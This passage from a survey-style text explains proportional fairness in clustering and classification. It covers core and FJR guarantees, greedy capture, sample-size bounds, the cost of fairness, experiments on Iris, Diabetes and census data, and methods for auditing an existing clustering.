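Exact solutions exist on trees, which are networks with only one route between any two nodes. Micha and Shah's algorithm picks a root and works inwards from the outermost branches. Whenever a node and the branches beyond it hold at least n/k people, the algorithm opens a centre at that node and removes that part of the tree. If anyone remains at the end, it opens a centre at the root. Some other networks have no exact solution, since a fine grid approximates city-block distance, for which no factor below 1.4 can always be achieved.

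Micha and Shah also proved two hardness results for Euclidean distance. Deciding whether a set of points has an exactly fair clustering is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Running greedy capture is also NP-hard when centres can go anywhere and the number of dimensions is large, but an efficient approximation still achieves any factor above 2.

### Clusters without centres

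Some clustering applications have no centres. In clustered federated learning, for instance, the devices in each cluster train a shared model, and each device benefits if the others in its cluster have similar data. Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024) extended the core to this setting in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*. Each person has a loss that depends on who else is in their cluster. A clustering is in the α-core if no group of at least n/k people could form its own cluster and cut every member's loss by more than a factor of α.

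If people's losses can take any values, no finite factor is always achievable. Suppose four students share two rooms, so any two of them are entitled to a room. Nobody will tolerate Dan or a room of three or more. Ana most wants to share with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ana. Someone has to share with Dan or be in a crowded room. If Cara shares with Dan, she can offer to share a room with Ben, who prefers her to Ana. The same thing happens whichever student is with Dan, and if three or more share a room, two of them can leave together.

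Losses based on distance rule out such extreme cases. Caragiannis and colleagues consider a person's maximum distance to anyone in their cluster and their average distance to its members, counting themselves at distance zero. They adapt greedy capture by growing balls around the people and closing each ball as soon as it has captured n/k people, rounded up. The balls must close because later arrivals could make the earlier members worse off, which would not happen if people cared only about their distance to a centre.

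This algorithm achieves a factor of 2 for maximum loss. Take any group S that might complain, and let i be its first member to join a cluster. Let R be the radius of the ball that captured i. Everyone in the cluster is within R of the ball's centre, and so within 2R of i. But at least one member of S must be at distance R or more from i, because otherwise a smaller ball around i would have captured n/k people sooner. Leaving with S can therefore reduce i's loss by at most half.

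The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for average loss. Only one member of S has to be at distance R from i, while the rest could be right beside i. If clusters have m people, i's average loss in S could be as low as R/m, and the guaranteed factor is 2m − 3, or 197 for clusters of 100 people. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the algorithm can do almost this badly. It is still unknown whether another method could guarantee a constant factor, but they do obtain one if only groups that exceed n/k by some fixed percentage can complain.

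Neither kind of loss always allows an exact solution. For average loss, Caragiannis and colleagues rule out any factor below about 1.366. They left the question open for maximum loss, and Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues settled it in *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty* (2025). Their example with nine people and three clusters rules out any factor below 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.149.

### Fully justified representation

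Caragiannis and colleagues therefore also study a weaker condition, fully justified representation (FJR). Under FJR, a group's complaint counts only if every member's new loss would be below the lowest loss that any member had before. In symbols, with ℓᵢ(S) for i's loss in the new cluster S and ℓⱼ for j's current loss, a complaint requires

max ℓᵢ(S) < min ℓⱼ, with both taken over the members of S.

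A clustering that satisfies FJR always exists, for arbitrary losses. A greedy algorithm finds one by repeatedly choosing, from the people not yet clustered, the group of at least n/k whose worst-off member has the lowest loss, and making that group a cluster. If fewer than n/k people are left, they form the last cluster. Suppose some group S had a valid complaint about the result. When the first member of S, call them i, joined a cluster, all of S was still available. The algorithm chose i's cluster when it could have chosen S, so i's loss is no higher than the highest loss anyone in S would have if S were a cluster, which contradicts the complaint.

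This guarantee can leave two people apart even when both would gain by sharing. In the example of the four students, let a student's loss be 0 with their favourite roommate, 1 with their second choice and infinite otherwise. The algorithm might put Ana with Ben and leave Cara with Dan. Ben and Cara would both gain by sharing, but their complaint doesn't count because Cara's new loss would be 1, which is no lower than Ben's current loss, so Cara stays with Dan.

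Finding the best group at each step is NP-hard. Greedy capture is efficient and satisfies FJR within a factor of 2 for maximum loss and 4 for average loss. The same clustering achieves both bounds.

FJR comes from research on elections in which voters approve any number of candidates for a committee. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026) has since proved that these elections always have a committee in the core itself, and that an efficient algorithm can find one. In clustering, the core can be empty, so there is still a reason to settle for FJR.

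### Combining both kinds of loss

People may care about both the centre of their cluster and its other members. For example, when a teacher divides a class into project teams, each student has preferences about the topic and about their teammates. Cookson, Shah and Yu (2025) call this setting semi-centroid clustering in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*.

Cookson, Shah and Yu prove that there is not always a clustering that is approximately in the core for each concern separately, however loose the two approximations are, even when both losses use the same distances. The designer therefore has to decide how much each concern matters and combine them. In their main model, a person's loss is their distance to the centre plus their maximum distance to anyone in the cluster. The two distances can come from different measures, such as interest in topics and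 friendship.

For this combined loss, a 3-core clustering always exists. The algorithm that finds it has two phases:

- The first phase repeatedly picks the group and centre with the lowest maximum loss, as in the construction for FJR, and records that loss, r, for each cluster.
- The second phase lets people switch clusters, but only if no original member of the new cluster would end up with a loss above c·r. They switch only if doing so lowers an upper limit on their own loss, which holds whatever anyone else does.

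The limit c is a compromise between the two versions of greedy capture. The version with centres allows people to switch clusters freely because they do not affect one another, while the version without centres allows no switching. The 3-core result uses c = 1.5.

The first phase is again NP-hard to carry out exactly. Cookson, Shah and Yu show that if it finds groups whose maximum loss is within a factor β of the best, the final clustering is in the α-core for

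α = ½(β + √(β(β + 8)) + 2).

Exact search has β = 1, which gives α = 3. The efficient method has β = 4, which gives α = 3 + 2√3 ≈ 6.46. When all distances between people are zero, the problem becomes ordinary clustering with centres, so the newer lower bound of 2.1508 also applies.

FJR is again easier to satisfy, and it can always hold exactly for the combined loss. When both concerns use the same distances, an efficient algorithm can also satisfy it for each concern separately, within a factor of 5 for centres and 2 for cluster members. If topics and friendships involve different distances, no pair of factors works in every case.

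### Proportional fairness and demographic balance

The best-known notion of fairness in clustering instead starts with named groups, such as men and women, and requires each cluster to contain them in roughly the same proportions as the whole population. Chen and colleagues explain that this is meant to prevent cluster membership from revealing who belongs to which group, so that later decisions based on the clusters cannot discriminate between them. Research on this notion continues. For example, *A (3+ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound* (2026) studies how to find clusterings that satisfy such limits while keeping points close to their cluster centers.

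That paper notes that a balanced solution exists exactly when putting everyone in one cluster is balanced, because merging two balanced clusters produces another balanced cluster. Balance therefore does not require anyone to be near a centre. Only the k-means objective favours short distances.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose 1,000 Black residents live in one compact neighbourhood and 1,000 white residents in another, far away, and the city can build two facilities. The core requires one in each neighbourhood, and if everyone uses the nearest, each facility serves only one race. Balance would require each facility to serve equal numbers of Black and white residents, so 1,000 people would have to travel to the other neighbourhood, for example 500 from each. That makes little sense for parks, but a city might well want it for schools.

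The core covers groups that nobody has named, so a minority that makes up at least 1/k of the population and lives close together can object to a distant centre even if the designer has no data on race. But a minority scattered across the region may have no site that would suit all its members better, and one smaller than n/k cannot object on its own. In the park example, the core would allow the villages' shared park to be in the most remote village, because the 100 people there would not object and the other 900 are too few to object without them.

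## Learning from samples and the measured cost of fairness

A website can check fairness only for the people in its data, but it will then apply its classifier to everyone else. A group that has no envy in the sample may still have envy in the population, because training can fit chance patterns in the sample.

### From a sample of people to a fair classifier

Hossain and colleagues proved a bound on how many people the designer needs. Let 𝒢 be the list of group pairs to compare, and |𝒢| its length. Suppose the sample contains at least

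512·ln(8|𝒢|/δ)/ε²

randomly drawn pairs of people. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the group envy measured in the sample is within ε of the group envy in the population. This holds for every group pair on the list and every classifier that training could have produced. A nearly identical argument covers group equitability.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 387,000 pairs of people for four groups, which make 12 ordered pairs. For 2²⁰ group pairs, about a million, it gives about 970,000. The requirement grows slowly because |𝒢| appears only inside a logarithm. The guarantee also covers every group pair on the list, whereas the earlier result of Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues for individual envy-freeness allows exceptions for some pairs of people.

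There is a second condition, which is much harder to meet. The sample must be so large that the available classifiers cannot fit random noise well. Hossain and colleagues work this out for linear classifiers, which score each outcome by a weighted sum of a person's features and choose the highest score. With d outcomes and m features, it is enough to have

4096·d³·m·ln(6dm/ε)/ε²

pairs. Their own experiment had five outcomes and 14 features, for which this comes to about 6 billion pairs, or more people than are alive. The formula describes a sample that is certainly large enough, and much smaller ones may do. In the experiment, some classifiers trained on only 100 people, and their violations were similar on new data. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the error eventually shrinks than a guide to how much data to collect.

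### Why small groups get little protection

The theorem's measure of envy also favours large groups. It averages over all pairs of people in the sample, counting zero for any pair that does not consist of one person from G and one from H. If each group makes up 1% of the population, only one random pair in 10,000 counts. The measured violation then cannot exceed 0.0001, even if everyone in G envies everyone in H as much as possible, so an estimate accurate to within 0.1 cannot show whether G envies H.

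To estimate the actual group envy to within 0.1, the designer would need ε = 0.00001, which requires a sample 100 million times as large. Larger groups have the same problem. With four equal groups, each ordered pair of groups accounts for a sixteenth of all pairs of people, so the measured violation is at most 0.0625, and ε = 0.1 is already too coarse. The result for a million group pairs is therefore much less useful, since most groups on so long a list are likely to be small.

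Testing a finished classifier takes far less data. The designer can draw new people directly from the two groups and doesn't have to account for every classifier that training might have chosen. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, about 740 pairs of people, one from each group, are enough to estimate group envy to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If each group makes up 1% of the population and the designer can find members only by random sampling, the designer would need to contact about 74,000 people.

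### From a sample of people to a fair clustering

A city might likewise survey some residents, choose sites that are fair to them, and hope that the sites are fair to everyone. Chen and colleagues showed that this works with a large enough sample, but their bound grows with the number of possible sites and is useless if centres can go anywhere. Micha and Shah removed that dependence for Euclidean distance. In t dimensions, their sample size is proportional to

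k²·(t·k·ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε².

If a clustering is in the α-core for such a sample, it is also in the α-core for the population with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that only groups with at least (1 + ε)n/k members can object.

The proof depends on the shape of the region containing the people who would support a complaint. For α above 1, the people who are more than α times closer to a proposed centre than to one existing centre lie inside a ball. Those who would support the complaint lie where k such balls overlap, one for each existing centre. These regions are too simple to pick out arbitrary groups of people, so a large sample accurately estimates the share of the population in every region at once, however many possible sites there are.

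Small groups are less of a problem here than in classification, because the core does not protect groups smaller than n/k, and the permitted error is a fraction of that threshold. But the bound still requires a large sample. The theorem gives the sample size only up to a constant factor. If that constant were 1, placing 11 parks on a map with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would take a sample of about 675,000 people, many more than the 11,000 residents in the earlier example. The result is more useful for a large country, because the sample size does not depend on population size.

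### The worst-case cost

Fairness can greatly increase loss even with perfect data. Hossain and colleagues give an example with two groups of n/2 people, one that wants ad 1 and one that wants ad 2. Each person has utility 1 for the ad they want and 0 for the other, but the website loses 1 whenever it shows someone the ad they want. Without a fairness constraint, the website achieves zero loss by showing everyone the ad they don't want, and each group envies the other by the maximum amount.

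Let p be the average probability that members of the first group see ad 1, and q the average probability that members of the second see ad 2. The first group has no envy if p ≥ 1 − q, and the second group's condition is the same inequality rearranged. The total loss is therefore

(n/2)·(p + q) ≥ n/2.

In this example, the "cost of fairness" is the profit the website made by showing users ads they did not want, and everything it loses is a gain in utility for those users.

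A variant for group equitability is less reassuring. Now the website loses 1 whenever it shows anyone ad 1, so by default it shows everyone ad 2, which only the second group wants. Equitability requires p = q, and the loss is

(n/2)·(p + 1 − q) = n/2,

whatever the common value is. The website can give everyone the ad they want or everyone the ad they do not want, at the same cost to itself. Minimizing loss subject to equitability gives it no reason to prefer the first.

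In clustering, fairness can increase the distances between people and their centres without limit. Chen and colleagues consider six people and three centres. Two people live at A, two live at B, 1 km away, and one each lives at C and D, which are extremely far from each other and from A and B. Each pair is entitled to a centre, so the core requires one at A and one at B. That leaves one centre for C and D, so someone must travel very far. Standard methods would put centres at C, D and either A or B, so that only two people would travel, 1 km each.

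Greedy capture can miss a fair clustering with a low total distance. Chen and colleagues therefore give another efficient method, for cases where centres can go at people's own locations. If some clustering in the α-core has total distance c, their method finds one with total distance at most 8c. But the fairness factor may weaken to 27(1 + α) + 1, which is 55 even if the original clustering was exactly in the core (α = 1).

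### The advertising simulation

Hossain and colleagues ran a simulation in 2020 to see what happens in less extreme cases. Each simulated person had 14 random features, and random linear functions of these determined the person's utility for each of five ads and the website's loss from showing it. The simulation usually divided people into four equal groups based on the first feature. Each reported result is an average over 40 runs, measured on 100 new people.

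The baseline method minimized only the website's loss. Two other methods also penalized group envy or unequal group utilities. These penalties discouraged violations but did not rule them out, and the program used an approximation that was easier to optimize.

With four groups, the envy penalty cut total group envy by at least about 50% compared with the baseline, and the equitability penalty cut total equitability violations by at least about 30%. When the number of groups varied and the training sample stayed at 100 people, the reductions were at least about 50% and 40%, respectively. Both methods had a higher loss than the baseline. A method that rewarded total utility did very well on fairness, but its loss was much higher than theirs.

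Hossain and colleagues also tried penalizing envy between individuals. This was slightly fairer and slightly more costly than penalizing group envy, but much slower because it adds a term for every ordered pair of people. For 100 people, that is 9,900 terms, compared with 12 for group envy.

The simulation shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence of how much would be lost by requiring fairness in practice. All the data were synthetic, and the simulated people had mild preferences. Each utility was a sum of 14 positive random terms, scaled so that a person's five utilities summed to 1. Most utilities therefore fell between about 0.15 and 0.25, which gave people little reason to envy each other. Real users may care far more about which ad, job or loan they are offered, and their interests may conflict more sharply with the website's.

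### Experiments on clustering

The clustering experiments used real data, though some of the data points were not people. In the first, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared fair methods for clustering with centres against k-means++, a standard algorithm for the k-means objective. Besides greedy capture, they tested local capture, which starts with random centres. Whenever at least n/k people would all gain enough from a new centre, it opens that centre and closes the one with the fewest users. It may never stop, but if it does, the result meets the chosen fairness factor.

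The results varied greatly between datasets:

- On Iris, which contains measurements of 150 flowers, k-means++ and Local Capture always found clusterings exactly in the core, with similar k-means objectives.
- On Diabetes, which contains the medical records of 768 patients, k-means++ was not always exactly fair, while Local Capture always achieved a factor below 1.01. Greedy capture did worse than k-means++ on both this dataset and Iris.
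- On KDD, a set of network traffic records, the two goals conflicted. The gaps between k-means++ and Local Capture were of three to four orders of magnitude.

Chen and colleagues suspect that outliers, which the core can ignore, caused the conflict on KDD. For k up to 10, adding at most three centres was enough to remove most of the conflict, bringing the solution within a factor of 1.2 of Local Capture's fairness and 1.5 of k-means++'s objective.

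In 2024, Caragiannis and colleagues tested clustering without centres and found a clearer advantage for greedy capture. They used the datasets Iris, Diabetes and Census Income, the last of which has demographic and financial data on 32,561 people. For Diabetes and Census Income, they drew 100 people at a time and repeated the test 40 times, with between 5 and 25 clusters. They compared greedy capture with k-means++ and with k-medoids, which minimizes total distance to centres chosen from the data.

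Greedy capture was considerably fairer than both by every measure. Its FJR factor stayed very close to 1, well below the proven limits of 4 and 2. It did modestly worse on three standard objectives, including the two its rivals try to minimize, but its values were always less than twice theirs.

The two studies together might suggest that standard methods are fair when people care about centres and unfair when they care about one another. In 2025, Cookson, Shah and Yu used the same three datasets to test cases where people care about both. A person's loss was λ times their distance to the farthest member of their cluster plus (1 − λ) times their distance to its centre. They varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9 with 15 clusters, and the number of clusters from 5 to 25 with λ = 0.5. They again used 40 samples of 100 people for the two larger datasets, and ran the algorithms 20 times on Iris.

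They tested two fair algorithms. One runs greedy capture without centres and then picks a centre for each cluster. The other, SemiBall, also lets people switch clusters within limits. At λ = 0.5, the proven core factors are 4 and about 5.9, but in the tests both algorithms had factors close to 1 for both the core and FJR. Both did somewhat worse than the standard methods on the usual objectives, though the difference was small when there were many clusters or when distance to the centre mattered most. SemiBall was as fair as the first algorithm and did better on those objectives.

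The results for k-medoids fit the suggested pattern, since it became almost as fair as the new algorithms when distance to the centre dominated. The results for k-means++ do not fit, because it was especially unfair in that case, even though Chen and colleagues had found it exactly fair on Iris when only centres mattered. The reason is unclear. Cookson, Shah and Yu recommend SemiBall or k-medoids, depending on λ, the number of clusters and how much the designer values fairness.

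These experiments are limited evidence about people. Each trial with 100 people measured fairness only among those 100 and did not test whether the result would hold for the full dataset. With 25 clusters, any four people were entitled to complain. The experiments also assumed that people want to be with others whose records are numerically similar. In the 2025 census data, the total distance from 100 people to their centres was around a million. Differences in age or working hours could not produce a total that large, so some feature with very large values must have dominated, and there is little reason to think people would choose their companions by it.

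### Checking an existing clustering

An organization may prefer to keep its usual algorithm and check whether the result is fair. Chen and colleagues show that this check is easy when the clustering uses centres and the list of possible sites is finite. For each site, the auditor divides each person's current distance by their distance to that site and ranks the ratios from highest to lowest. The ratio at position ⌈n/k⌉ is the largest factor by which every member of an entitled group could cut their distance by switching to that site. The highest such value over all sites is the clustering's exact core factor.

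Without centres, each person's gain depends on who else joins the new cluster, so the auditor cannot rank people separately. Checking every group is hopeless, since 100 people contain about 17 trillion groups of ten. Caragiannis and colleagues found a way to estimate the FJR factor by examining at most n groups:

1. As in the construction for FJR, find the group of at least n/k remaining people whose worst-off member would have the lowest loss.
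2. Divide the lowest current loss in the group by the highest loss anyone in it would have in the new cluster, and record the ratio.
3. Remove only the person with the lowest current loss, and repeat until fewer than n/k people remain.

The answer is the highest ratio recorded. It is exact if step 1 always finds the best group, but finding that group is again NP-hard. The efficient version picks groups as greedy capture does. The true factor is then at least the answer, and at most 4 times the answer for average loss or 2 times for maximum loss. For example, if the answer for maximum loss is 1.5, the true factor is between 1.5 and 3.

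To see why so few groups are enough, let T be the group with the strongest complaint, let i be the first member of T whom the audit removes, and let S be the group the audit was examining when it removed i. All of T was still available then, so the highest new loss in S is at most 2 times the highest new loss in T, or 4 times for average loss. Person i had the lowest current loss in S, and the lowest current loss in T is no higher than i's. The ratio for T is therefore at most 2 times the ratio for S, or 4 times for average loss.

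This argument fails for the core, which compares each person's current loss with their own new loss. Person i's new loss could be much lower than the highest new loss in T, so i might gain far more from joining T than the audit's ratio for S indicates. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open whether any efficient algorithm can estimate the core factor to within a constant. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient audit of FJR can improve on the factor of 2 for maximum loss.

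Cookson, Shah and Yu measured exact core and FJR factors by solving integer programs, optimization problems whose variables must be whole numbers. This took so much computation that they had to use samples of 100 people from the two larger datasets, even though the clustering algorithms could handle far more.
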